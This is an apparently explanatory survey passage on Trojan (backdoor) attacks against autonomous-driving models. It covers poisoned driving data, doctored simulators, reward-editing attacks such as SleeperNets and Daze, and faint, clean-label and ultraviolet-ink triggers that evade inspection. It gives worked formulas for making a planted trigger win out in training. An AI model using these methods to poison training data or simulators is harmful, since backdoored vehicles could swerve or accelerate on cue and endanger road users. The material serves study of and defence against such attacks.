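# Trojan attacks on autonomous vehicles through simulators and training data

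## Driving models, their training data and hidden triggers

A Trojan attack on an autonomous vehicle targets the training of its driving model. The attacker gets the model to learn a hidden rule, so that it drives properly until a chosen pattern appears and then does something the attacker picked. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical case in which someone downloads a self-driving network published by a company, alters it so that the vehicle makes a U-turn whenever a special sign stands by the road, and republishes it. Without the sign, the altered copy drives like the original, and the two differ only in large tables of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them. The same team then built a milder version in a driving simulator, with a roadside billboard as the sign.

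Much of the literature calls this a backdoor attack. Strictly, the backdoor is the hidden behaviour that the attack leaves in the trained model.

### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car must turn sensor readings into movements of the steering wheel, throttle and brake many times a second. Engineers have traditionally split this work into stages. Perception uses camera images, laser scans (lidar) and radar returns to identify what surrounds the car. Prediction estimates where moving objects will go next. Planning chooses a path, often as a row of nearby points called waypoints, and control converts that path into steering angles and pedal positions. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) explains that most companies combine several sensors because each has a weakness: cameras are cheap but only allow an estimate of distance, lidar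 is accurate but works less well in bad weather, and radar works in bad weather but gives a poor picture.

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes a small pipeline of this sort. One neural network, trained on 2,500 labelled images, classified each pixel as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or something else, and another judged whether the car was near an intersection. A hand-written planner then switched between five states (follow the road, turn left, turn right, cross the intersection, stop for a hazard), and a standard feedback controller steered the car. Only the perception networks had learned from data, so poisoned images could have given the planner false information about the street but could not have changed its rules.

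An end-to-end model merges several of these stages into one learned system. In the narrowest form, a network maps camera images directly to steering, as PilotNet did on real roads after training on human driving. The term has since broadened. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current systems keep intermediate steps, such as a map-like view of the scene from above, but train them together for the final driving task. Many also output a planned trajectory instead of a steering angle. Developers adopted joint training because separately built modules fit together badly. For example, a detector with excellent scores may still not give the planner what it needs.

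The merger also lets poisoned data affect driving more directly. A backdoor in a sign recogniser produces a wrong label, which other parts of the car may or may not act on. An end-to-end model learns driving decisions from its training data, so poisoned data can train it to turn the wheel when a particular pattern appears in the image.

### Copying a driver, or learning by trial

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent approaches to end-to-end driving. Imitation learning, or behavioural cloning, trains a model to copy recorded driving. Each record pairs sensor data with the driver's action, and training adjusts the model until its output is close to that action. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a person drove a simulated car with a physical wheel and pedals,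 and pressed buttons on the wheel to mark the intended route, because the same view of a junction can come before a left or a right turn. The driver tried to avoid collisions but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so the recordings don't teach a model to stop at a red light. Because the recordings define correct driving for the model, including what the driver left out, a few doctored ones can affect how it drives.

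Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, without recordings of a driver. The model tries an action, receives a new observation and a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that increase its total reward. Dosovitskiy and colleagues rewarded speed and progress towards the goal, and penalized collision damage and straying onto the sidewalk or into the opposite lane. Their model trained for 10 million steps, equivalent to about 12 days of non-stop driving, while their imitation model trained on about 14 hours of human driving. They considered 10 million steps little for reinforcement learning. Guan and colleagues judge reinforcement learning to be less dominant than imitation in end-to-end driving, and most useful for teaching a model to interact with traffic and recover from its own errors.

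Developers can collect data for imitation learning in a simulator, where someone drives through virtual streets while the software records images and actions. Reinforcement learning depends far more heavily on the simulator, which produces every observation the model gets, every consequence of its actions, and the measurements from which the developer calculates reward. Developers can also use the simulator for closed-loop tests of models trained by either method. In these tests, the model's actions affect its later observations, as they would on a road but not in a fixed recording.

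Three simulators recur in this research. CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving that returns camera images and data on speed, position and collisions. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as widely used in research and industry. The online school Udacity wrote its simulator to teach students to clone driving behaviour. It collects images and steering angles while a user steers round a track, as Campus Technology reported in *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code* (2017). Eclipse SUMO, which staff at the German Aerospace Center started in 2001, simulates traffic by moving each vehicle individually through a road network on its own route.

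### Triggers, targets and two measures

The trigger is the pattern, object or event that activates the backdoor. The target action is the output the attacker wants when the trigger appears, such as accelerating or steering right. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the paths of one or more other vehicles as the trigger. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti with a cue in the text, because it attacks a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input.

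Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples. The poisoning rate is the share of examples, or of time steps in reinforcement learning, in which the trigger appears. Attack success rate is how often the model gives the target output when the trigger is present. Clean performance is how well the poisoned model does its normal job when the trigger is absent. Neither of these last two measures means much alone. For example, a model that always steered right would have a perfect attack success rate for the target "steer right" but poor clean performance.

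In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) write both aims as quantities to minimise. Let s be an observation, δ(s) be s with the trigger added, and a⁺ be the target action. If the model chooses from a short list of actions, the attack error is the probability that it picks something other than a⁺ when given δ(s), averaged over observations. Steering and throttle are continuous, so the model cannot be expected to match a⁺ exactly, and the error is instead the largest difference in any one component between a⁺ and the action taken. They measure clean performance with V(s), the total reward a model can expect from s onward in the ordinary task, with later rewards discounted. An attack is stealthy when V(s) differs little between the poisoned model and one trained without interference.

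Success rates from different studies rarely measure the same event. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, attacked a driving world model, a learned model that predicts the next camera frames so that a planner can act on them. They trained it to predict that an oncoming delivery rider in yellow would disappear. With 5% of the training clips poisoned, the rider vanished from the predicted frames in 92.5% of triggered tests, the planner kept going where it should have slowed or stopped in 90.3%, and both happened in 86.2%. All three figures are attack success rates, but none measures collisions.

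### The stop sign with a sticker

Shuai and colleagues trace backdoor research to work on image classifiers such as *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* describes outsourced training, in which a customer sends a network design and data to a contractor, gets trained weights back, and accepts them if their accuracy on a private set of test images is high enough. A dishonest contractor therefore has to insert a backdoor and still pass that test.

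The team used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a network that located each sign and sorted it into one of three classes: stop, speed limit or warning. They chose three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They digitally pasted a trigger onto copies of the stop signs, relabeled those copies "speed limit", and trained the network on the mixture of clean and altered images.

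| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A customer who looked only at average accuracy would probably have accepted all three poisoned networks. But in the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a careful customer might have questioned that drop.

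The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the trigger can work as a physical note as well as a digitally pasted image, but a single photograph is not enough to estimate how often it would.

A further experiment simulated a second user who took a poisoned US network, kept its early layers and retrained the last ones on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network classified clean Swedish signs slightly more accurately than an equivalent built without poisoning (74.9% against 72.7%). On signs with the trigger, its accuracy was 61.6%, against 70.2% for the unpoisoned equivalent, so retraining had weakened the backdoor without removing it.

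BadNets showed that a model with a backdoor can pass ordinary accuracy tests, because the test images do not contain the trigger. That finding is still relevant, but the experiment is dated. It attacked a three-class sign recogniser from 2017, used still images, and did not involve a car's steering or braking.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A billboard can also mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. *DeepBillboard* (2018) designed billboard images that caused average steering errors of up to 26.44 degrees in unaltered steering models. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues made minor changes to camera images that caused a steering classifier to output whatever class they chose. Both attacks use adversarial examples, inputs that exploit an existing weakness in an honestly trained model when it is in use.

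A trojan and an adversarial example can look identical on the road, since in either case a car passes a sign and swerves, but only the trojan depends on tampering with the model's training. An attacker who controls training can choose the trigger. Someone making an adversarial example needs no access to training but has to search for a pattern that works, and a physical version must keep working as distance, angle and light change. One way to tell the two apart is to test the same pattern on an untouched model. When Gu and colleagues poisoned a network to misread any sign bearing a yellow square, it got only 1.3% of such signs right. An unpoisoned network got 82.0% right with the square and 90.0% without it, so the poisoned training caused most of the drop.

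Defences against adversarial examples do not automatically work against backdoors either. Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples bugs in non-malicious models. They expect backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs are fixed, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular features and treat them specially. The two kinds of attack sometimes overlap. Liu, Ma and colleagues calculated their triggers from the model's internal responses, much as one would for an adversarial example, and then retrained the model to respond to them. Terminology also varies, and *Safety2Drive* (2025), a set of test scenarios for driving systems, classifies backdoors as a type of adversarial attack.

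### Where an attacker can get in

Recorded driving data is the most obvious entry point. The attacker only needs to add or change some of the files that a developer trains on, as a data supplier or an employee might. Shuai and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small share of the clips used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) but cannot change the recorded actions or the software that runs in the car.

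Someone without access to the files could instead place an object in front of the camera while a developer is recording, or in the virtual street of a simulated scene. This requires access to the location or the scene, which is usually not enough on its own. In imitation learning, the object is useful to the attacker only if the action recorded with it is the target action, so the attacker must also influence the driving, falsify the label, or rely on moments when that action is correct anyway. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) distinguishes dirty-label poisoning, in which altered examples carry a false label, from clean-label poisoning, in which the label still fits. However the trigger enters the training data, it must appear again on the road. A sign needs little more than a post to hold it, while a trigger made of traffic movements requires cars under the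 attacker's control.

Whoever writes or distributes a simulator controls what the model observes and what happens after each of its actions. Rathbun and colleagues show that this control is enough to plant a backdoor, even when the developer computes the rewards separately and the simulator's author never sees them. Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning needed access to the rewards, and some also needed access to the training machine's memory.

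A world model, or learned simulator, can generate scenes for training other models, so an attacker who corrupts its data or weights may not need access to the driving model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, argue that one poisoned generator could produce many poisoned training runs for models that were not attacked directly. For driving, this is a plausible extrapolation from poisoning experiments on generative models. Conventional simulators are already adding learned components. In *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (2025), MattRoweEAIF announced on the project's website that CARLA now integrates Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA model that uses text prompts to change the buildings, vehicles, weather or lighting in the simulator's output. Users of that feature rely on the model's weights as well as on CARLA's code.

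The last way in is through ready-made weights, which an attacker can alter without the original data or any contact with the developer. Liu, Ma and colleagues needed only full access to a published model. They reconstructed stand-in training inputs from the model itself and could alter even a complex network within a day. The attacker must then get someone to use the altered copy, for instance by posting it online as an "improved" version, as *Neural Cleanse* suggests. Gu and colleagues examined how well the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular download site at the time, would have protected its users. They found 22 entries with no checksum, the short code that lets a user verify that a file is the one its publisher posted. One well-liked model's checksum did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments beneath it mentioned this. They recommended digital signatures, which would expose a swapped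 file but not a backdoor that the original publisher had trained in.

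## Why training teaches a model to obey a trigger

A poisoned dataset or doctored simulator produces a backdoor through ordinary training, in which the developer's own software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error or increase its reward. The attacker only has to arrange the data or the simulator so that a model that obeys the trigger scores better than one that ignores it.

### The loss as a mixture

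Imitation learning scores a model by its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the recorded actions, averaged over all the examples. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, describe a poisoned dataset as a mixture. Each example comes from a poisoned source with probability ρ, the poisoning rate, and from a clean source otherwise. The loss of a model f then has two parts:

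L(f) = (1 − ρ) × (average error of f on clean examples) + ρ × (average error of f on poisoned examples)

Training software reduces the total loss on clean and poisoned examples together, because nothing in the files marks an example as poisoned. The two sets conflict only where the same input has two different labels. If the trigger is visible in the poisoned inputs, it makes them different from clean inputs, so a flexible enough model can fit both sets.

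Suppose that 99% of the frames in a dataset show a straight road with the steering label 0. The other 1% show the same road with a particular sign beside it, and their label is 0.5, a firm turn to the right. A model that ignores the sign has to give the same answer for every frame. Its best answer is the average label, 0.005, which gives a mean squared error of 0.99 × 0.005² + 0.01 × 0.495² = 0.002475. A model that steers at 0 without the sign and at 0.5 with it has an error of 0, so training favours the model that uses the sign.

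On ordinary frames, the model that ignores the sign steers at 0.005, because the poisoned labels have pulled its single answer slightly to the right, while the backdoored model steers at 0. Their mean squared errors are 0.000025 and 0, so an ordinary test barely separates them, and the backdoored model scores slightly better. A model trained on clean data alone would also steer at 0, so a developer could test any number of ordinary frames without finding a difference between it and the backdoored model.

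Using the sign reduces the model's mean squared error by ρ(1 − ρ)d², where ρ is the poisoning rate and d is the difference between the planted label and the normal one. With d = 0.5 and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the reduction is about 0.00025. Human drivers don't hold the wheel perfectly still, and if their steering varied around the ideal with a standard deviation of 0.1, that would add 0.01 to every model's error, forty times the reduction. Using the sign would still lower the loss, but a developer would struggle to notice the change, and the model might not learn to use the sign in a short or noisy training run.

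Many training methods also penalise large weights, to discourage a model from leaning too heavily on any one feature. Suppose that the sign registers in the model's input with strength m, and the model multiplies it by a weight w to get a steering angle. Training then minimises ρ(wm − 0.5)² + λw², where λ sets the size of the penalty, and the resulting angle is

0.5 × ρm² / (ρm² + λ)

With ρ and λ both at 0.01 and m at 1, the model turns by only 0.25 when the sign appears, half of what the attacker planted. Doubling m raises the turn to 0.4. Because the strength m is squared, a sign that registers ten times as strongly makes up for a poisoning rate a hundred times lower.

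The calculation depends on the poisoned labels being wrong for the scene, but clean-label methods rely on the model learning the trigger as a shortcut.

### How little poison is enough

Wang, Kundu and colleagues studied attacks that add the same fixed change to every poisoned input, first for a classifier with two classes and then for generative models. They found that the poisoning rate, the trigger's size and direction (which features of the input it changes), and the distribution of the clean data together determine how well the attack works. A trigger of a given size is most effective in the direction in which clean examples thin out fastest. If clean inputs do not vary in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction can be enough. This is because, as in the steering example, the model can attach any output to inputs that never occur in ordinary data without raising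 its error on ordinary data.

Their bounds are less informative when very few examples are poisoned. The bound on error for triggered inputs grows in proportion to 1/ρ, so with a single poisoned example among n it grows with n and soon allows almost any error. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* and prove that, under certain conditions, one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. Earlier proofs for a single example assumed that the attacker knew all the training data or its exact distribution. This proof assumes the attacker knows only general facts, including the number of training examples, a limit on their size, the design of the model and how the developer will train it.

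The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. During training, every example that the classifier gets wrong, or gets right by too small a margin, changes the weights to improve the answer. A random direction in a space with very many dimensions is nearly at right angles to most ordinary examples. If the attacker's example is large and points in such a direction, training on ordinary examples does little to undo its effect on the weights. The trigger is a multiple of the same example, and adding it to an input later is enough to make the classifier give the answer the attacker wants.

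The same paper covers linear regression, where the output is a number, as it is for steering. For regression, the attacker must also be able to query the trained model. The harm to clean performance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and a linear model loses no clean performance if ordinary data do not vary in the chosen direction.

The proof requires a poisoned example whose size grows with the number of training examples. This is a difficulty for driving datasets because a camera pixel has a maximum brightness, so an attacker cannot scale an image up indefinitely. In tests on standard datasets, including handwritten digits and small photographs, Peinemann and colleagues reached 100% attack success with examples far smaller than the proof requires. But they did not study whether a developer's filters would catch such an example, and inputs of unusual size are an obvious thing to filter for. The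 result shows that poisoned data is not always harmless, however small its share of the dataset, but it does not establish that one doctored frame could corrupt a modern driving model.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) gives reason to doubt the penalty formula's suggestion that a stronger trigger always helps the attacker. It models the data as two overlapping bell-shaped clouds and analyses linear models whose training penalises large weights. In these models, clean accuracy depends on the model's alignment with the genuine task, while attack success depends on a separate quantity, its alignment with the trigger. The analysis includes a rise in clean accuracy that occurs only when data are limited, so theories that assume far more examples than input features miss it. The same effects appeared in ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network. Since the two alignments are distinct,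 a good score on clean data is weak evidence that the trigger had no effect.

### Turning a written switch into weights

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), an early experiment on simulated contests, shows that a mixture of normal and triggered examples can teach a model whole sequences of behaviour. The team started with a controller that was explicitly programmed to play to win unless its opponent made the trigger move, in which case it lost as fast as possible. Anyone who read the controller's code would find that branch, so the team recorded its games and trained a neural network to copy them. Some games contained the trigger and a quick defeat, and the others were normal.

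The recordings left out the variable that signaled to the controller whether the trigger had occurred, so the network had to infer it from the opponent's movements. The network also had to keep losing after the trigger had ended, so the team chose a type with short-term memory. In four contests between simulated walking figures, including a race and a form of sumo, the network's win rate fell by 17% to 37% once the opponent showed the trigger. Without the trigger, it performed about as well as a normal network.

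The backdoor was weaker than the error-free one in the steering example. Its trigger was an opponent standing still, which is harder to pick out than a sign, and its effect had to last for many steps. Still, the experiment shows how imitation takes a hidden rule that was a readable branch in the code and spreads it over the network's weights.

### Rewards in place of labels

Reinforcement learning needs a separate argument because it has no labelled answers for an attacker to falsify. Its theory describes a task in terms of states, actions, transitions and rewards. A state is the situation the model faces, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state after a given action, so it covers everything from tyre grip to other drivers' reactions.

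A policy is the model's way of choosing actions. Its value in a state s, written V(s), is the discounted total of future rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Training algorithms are designed to approach an optimal policy, so an attacker who can change the task tries to make the target action optimal whenever the trigger is present.

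*TrojDRL* (2019), one of the first attacks of this kind, taught a model to obey a trigger by changing its rewards. When the trigger was on the screen of an Atari game, the model received +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. This works if the consequences of a single action are small. In Breakout, for example, the player can often stand still for several steps without penalty.

A fixed bonus can fail in driving, and Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that no fixed bonus works for every task. A toy task from the same team's next paper, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), shows why. The model makes a single decision between an action that leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and one that ends the episode at once with no reward. In driving terms, the choice is between staying on the road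 and swerving into a barrier. With γ at 0.99, staying on the road is worth 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99, and swerving is worth 0. If the attacker wants the swerve, a bonus of 1 for swerving and a penalty of 1 for staying change the values to 1 and 98, so the model will still stay on the road. The attacker would have to raise both the bonus and the penalty to about 50.

If a model receives a large fixed bonus whenever the trigger appears, it may learn to take a slow route over a fast one, because the slow route has more steps on which the trigger could appear. This would make ordinary driving worse and might expose the attack.

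The SleeperNets attack adapts the reward to each situation instead. In a triggered state it replaces the normal reward with

1 − γV(s′) for the target action, and 0 − γV(s′) for any other

where V(s′) is the value of the state that comes next. The subtraction exactly cancels the future. In the toy task, the next state is worth 100 if the model stays on the road, so that choice gets a reward of −99 now and future rewards worth 99, for a total of 0. The swerve gets 1. A further correction to the reward one step earlier prevents these changes from affecting the value of ordinary states.

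Rathbun, Amato and Oprea prove that a policy for the altered task is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. They also prove that it is optimal in the ordinary states if and only if it is optimal in the original task. In practice the attacker does not know V, so after an episode has finished, SleeperNets estimates V from the rewards that followed each step and then edits the stored record. To do this, the attacker must have broken into the computer used to train the model.

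In Highway Merge, a simulated motorway task where the car should move left to make room for a vehicle joining the road, SleeperNets made the model merge right in 100% of triggered tests, compared with 57.2% for a version of TrojDRL. Without the trigger, the SleeperNets model kept 99.0% of the normal reward.

### What happens when rewards have limits

A reward of −99 stands out in a task whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. SleeperNets places no upper limit on how much it can change rewards, which its inventors call its main limitation. Many training programs already clip rewards to a fixed range, often for reasons unrelated to security, and a simple rule that flags anything outside the range would expose the attack with no false alarms. The inception paper calculates the effect of clipping on the toy task. This table shows the value of each action, assuming the trigger appears only at the moment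 of decision.

| Training | Swerving (the target action) | Staying on the road |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 99 |
| Fixed bonus and penalty of 1 | 1 | 98 |
| SleeperNets | 1 | 0 |
| SleeperNets with rewards clipped to 0–1 | 1 | 99 |
| Inception attack with rewards in 0–1 | 100 | 99 |

Forcing the model to take the target action during training, as a stronger version of TrojDRL did, doesn't help the attacker either. Forcing makes the model try the swerve more often without increasing the reward for swerving.

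The inception attack in the last row falsifies the model's record of what it did. The attacker finds a step on which the model made a good choice, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the target action. The record now pairs the swerve with the results of staying on the road, and the attacker can add a bonus of 1 without pushing the reward outside its normal range. Again, the paper proves that an optimal policy in the altered task always takes the target action in triggered states and remains optimal in the original task.

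Results on Highway Merge show the practical limits of such a proof. With rewards kept within normal limits, SleeperNets succeeded in 1.5% of triggered tests and TrojDRL in 1.2%, although the trigger appeared in a larger share of training steps than in the earlier SleeperNets experiment. The inception attack averaged 61.6%, with wide variation between training runs. Rathbun and colleagues suggest some reasons. All rewards in this task are positive, so the attacker cannot impose a penalty. Models also learn the task quickly, and a crash ends the episode, so merging right at the wrong moment loses all later reward.

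The theorem still holds for the task it describes. But the altered task did not match the ideal because the attacker had to estimate which actions were good, and the trained model did not match it because training produced an approximate policy.

### Punishing disobedience without touching the rewards

All these attacks read or change the rewards, which a simulator's developer often cannot do. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues present Daze, an attack that alters the consequences of actions instead.

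If the model obeys a trigger in the simulator by taking the target action, the simulator instead carries out the action the model would have chosen without the trigger. If the model does anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for a while. The physics and the developer's reward function stay the same, and the random actions earn low rewards because they make the vehicle drive badly.

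To see the incentive to obey the trigger, suppose a normal step earns 1, a random step earns −1, and a spell of random actions lasts three steps. A model that obeys the trigger earns 3 over the next three steps, while one that ignores it earns −3, a difference of 6. If the model obeys with probability q, its expected loss at each trigger is 6(1 − q), which shrinks as q rises and reaches zero only when the model always obeys. If random steps also earned 1, as they might in an empty car park where the car has nowhere to go, ignoring the trigger would not reduce the reward, and the model would have no incentive to learn the rule.

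The theory therefore has to assume that random behaviour is bad. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A policy is reasonable if, in every state, its value is greater than the average of Q(s, a) over actions chosen uniformly at random. The theory assumes that for any policy that fails this test, some reasonable policy does better, so random choice is never part of an optimal policy. Taken literally, the published formula is stronger, because the better policy must have a higher value in every state, including states from which the car would never reach the place where it acts at random. The proof uses only the weaker claim that an unreasonable policy cannot be optimal.

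Given the assumption, two theorems follow.

1. If a policy is optimal in the altered task, it takes the target action in every triggered state.
2. If a policy is optimal in the altered task, it is also optimal in the original task in every ordinary state.

For steering and throttle, the first theorem guarantees only an action within a tolerance that the attacker chooses.

The proof compares the altered task, where disobeying a trigger leads to a period of random actions, with a harmless version that has the same triggers and periods but lets the model choose its own actions during them. Any policy in the altered task is equivalent to one in the harmless version that acts at random during those periods, so the altered task cannot offer more reward. A policy that always obeys never enters such a period, so it can earn as much as the best policy in the harmless version. A policy that sometimes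 disobeys is equivalent to one that sometimes acts at random, which by assumption is not optimal.

The second theorem takes little further argument. An optimal policy never disobeys, so it is never forced to take a random action, and the altered task works just like the original for that policy. In the ideal case, a test of ordinary driving therefore cannot reveal the backdoor, because the policy with the backdoor is as good as the best policy without one.

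The result can hold even if the assumption fails in particular states. At a fork between two equally short routes, a random choice is as good as any other. But Rathbun and colleagues point out that the car will soon reach a place where random actions do harm, and it may still be acting randomly when it gets there. The incentive disappears only if nothing the car does afterwards matters, for example on the last step of an episode.

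In the simulator, accelerating in response to the trigger is harmless because the simulator never carries out the acceleration, but on the road the car does accelerate.

### From optimal policies to trained models

The theorems describe optimal policies, but training may not produce one. To learn the advantage of obeying, a model has to try the target action while the trigger is present. With five possible actions, a model choosing at random would do so about once in every five triggers. With continuous steering and throttle, if each must fall within a particular tenth of its range, it would do so about once in a hundred. The practical version of Daze makes the target action easier to learn by shortening the random spell when the model's action is closer to the target. Even so, in one simulated robot task, the attack's success rate fell below half when the spells were very short.

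The proofs also require that triggered states never coincide with normal ones. If they do coincide, clean data can nearly erase the backdoor. In the steering example, suppose that the attacker's sign also stands beside some ordinary roads, and that there are nine clean frames with the sign and a label of 0 for every poisoned frame with a label of 0.5. If nothing else in the picture distinguishes the clean frames from the poisoned ones, the best output for the sign is the average, 0.05, which is a tenth of the turn the attacker wanted.

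A similar conflict arises in reinforcement learning if the trigger also occurs naturally, because the same observation then requires the target action in one case and normal driving in the other. The SleeperNets paper notes that an attack can still work if natural occurrences are rare enough. A common object attracts less attention as a trigger, but clean data may contain many examples of it that contradict the planted rule.

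The proofs treat a trigger as either present or absent, so they do not cover partial triggers. On a real road, a sign first appears as a few pixels and grows as the car approaches, and a lorry may hide half of it. The mixture loss scores a model's answers on the training examples, but it does not determine the answer to half a sign, which depends on how the particular network generalises. The theorems also do not cover differences between simulated and real camera images.

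Experiments have to settle these questions, as well as how much poisoned data it takes to attack a large driving model and whether one wrong action leads to a crash. Some measures of attack success don't test for crashes. For SleeperNets, the team recorded an ordinary episode, added the trigger to every observation and calculated how likely the model was to choose the target action at each one. The car did not carry out those actions, so the 100% success rate in Highway Merge measures how likely the model was to choose to merge right, not how often it crashed.

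## Tests on recorded data with poison that people overlook

A test on recorded data feeds stored images or vehicle tracks to a trained model and compares the output with the right answer. Researchers can run thousands of these tests with little effort, and much of the work on hiding poison relies on them. Attackers hide poison because someone may inspect the training data. A careful inspector would have noticed the stop-sign images that Gu and colleagues poisoned, since each showed a sticker and had a plainly wrong label. Later researchers call their attacks invisible, hidden or stealthy, but they use these words for three different things.

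Some triggers are changes that a network can detect but are too faint for a person to see, such as a slight shift in brightness. Other attacks keep the trigger out of the training data. The poisoned examples look normal and have correct labels, although the trigger may be a bright patch when the attacker uses it. In the remaining cases the trigger is in plain view but looks ordinary, like mud, a traffic cone or the graffiti in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*. As a defence, filtering noise out of camera images may remove a faint pattern but will not remove graffiti, and checking labels will not find poisoned examples whose labels are correct.

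### Patterns too faint to see

In the same 2018 paper as their billboard experiment, Liu, Ma and colleagues measured how much an attack's success rate drops when its trigger is made fainter. They tested a small stamp at four levels of transparency. When added to a photograph, the stamp was supposed to make a face recognition network identify anyone as one chosen person.

| Transparency of the stamp | Success on the original data (people the network had learned) | Success on outside data (other people) |
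|---|---|---|
| 0% (opaque) | 98.8% | 100% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 59.2% | 98.7% |
| 70% | 36.2% | 91.0% |

Accuracy on unstamped photographs of people the network had learned to recognize stayed at about 72% however faint the stamp was, so fainter stamps did not help the attacker on that measure. The gap between the two right-hand columns is probably because the network responds strongly to a face it has learned, and a faint stamp has to outweigh that response. In the penalty formula for steering, fading a stamp to 70% transparency, or roughly 0.3 of full strength, would be like cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 11.

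The test is a rough guide at best. It measured how often the attack succeeded, not whether people could see the stamp, and a 70% transparent square is faint but still visible. The paper's overview also lists a 70% transparent face trigger with 95.5% success, which is hard to reconcile with the 36.2% above unless the 70% there refers to opacity.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, laid faint stripes over photographs of German traffic signs. They kept every label correct by altering only signs that already belonged to the target class. If the target was the 50 km/h limit, for example, they put stripes on a fifth of the 50 km/h signs. Their network sorted 16 kinds of sign with about 1,000 training images each, so only about 200 of 16,000 images had stripes. Stripes on any other sign were supposed to make the trained network read it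 as a 50 km/h limit.

Correct labels make the attack harder, because the network can learn them without the trigger. A striped 50 km/h sign is recognisable without its stripes, so using them reduces the training loss very little. Success ranged from 26% to 93%, depending on the target sign and the strength of the stripes at test time, which often had to be rather high for the attack to work. Even these figures are averages over the seven kinds of sign that were easiest to attack. Accuracy on clean signs stayed above 95% in every class. Barni and colleagues describe the stripes as nearly, but not perfectly, invisible.

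Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, slightly warped the whole image instead of adding a pattern, reasoning that people notice a small distortion less easily than something that does not belong in the picture. On 43 kinds of German traffic sign, their network classified 98.97% of clean images correctly and gave the attacker's label to 98.78% of warped ones. It still classified 98.01% of images correctly when they varied the warp at random, so it was responding to one particular distortion. The attacker in this study controls all of training and changes the labels, so the poisoned examples are mislabelled even though the trigger is hard to see.

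The study also tested whether people notice the trigger. Trained viewers accepted 38.6% of the warped images as genuine and wrongly rejected 17.4% of the clean images shown alongside them. They accepted 8.7% of images with a pasted patch and 2.7% of images with stripes of the kind that Barni and colleagues used. Warping was the best disguise tested, but the title's word "imperceptible" is too strong, because the viewers still caught about three in five warped images.

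Nguyen and Tran then photographed warped images on a screen and reported success near 100%, even when the photographs were poor. This is some evidence that a warp can still work after being photographed. But the team had warped the images digitally before displaying them. On a road, an attacker would have to interfere with the image between the camera and the model, or put up a distorted sign whose apparent shape would change as the car approached.

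Distance also removes fine detail. On a camera with 2,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, a sign 0.75 metres wide covers about 29 pixels at 50 metres and fewer than 10 at 150 metres. A pattern of six light and six dark stripes needs at least 12 pixels, so the camera cannot resolve it until the car is within about 120 metres. Glare, motion blur and image compression then reduce the contrast, which is already low in a faint pattern. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) states that common preprocessing can defeat faint image triggers.

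*FIGhost* (2025) avoids some of these problems with a physical trigger that the attacker can switch on. The trigger is fluorescent ink on a traffic sign, which glows when someone shines ultraviolet light on it from a distance. The beam is invisible, but the ink is hard to see only until it glows. A sign detector and a vision-language model both read the sign correctly until the beam hits it, and then misread it. The glow depends on lighting and distance, so *FIGhost* simulates different conditions when training the backdoor.

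### Correct labels and hidden triggers

The early layers of an image classifier turn the pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, called features, and the last layer assigns a class from those numbers alone. Because an image has far more pixels than features, two images that look nothing alike to a person can have nearly identical features.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to make poison with correct labels. Let t be the picture that the attacker wants the network to misread, b an ordinary picture from another class, and f(x) the features of a picture x. The poisoned picture is the x that minimises

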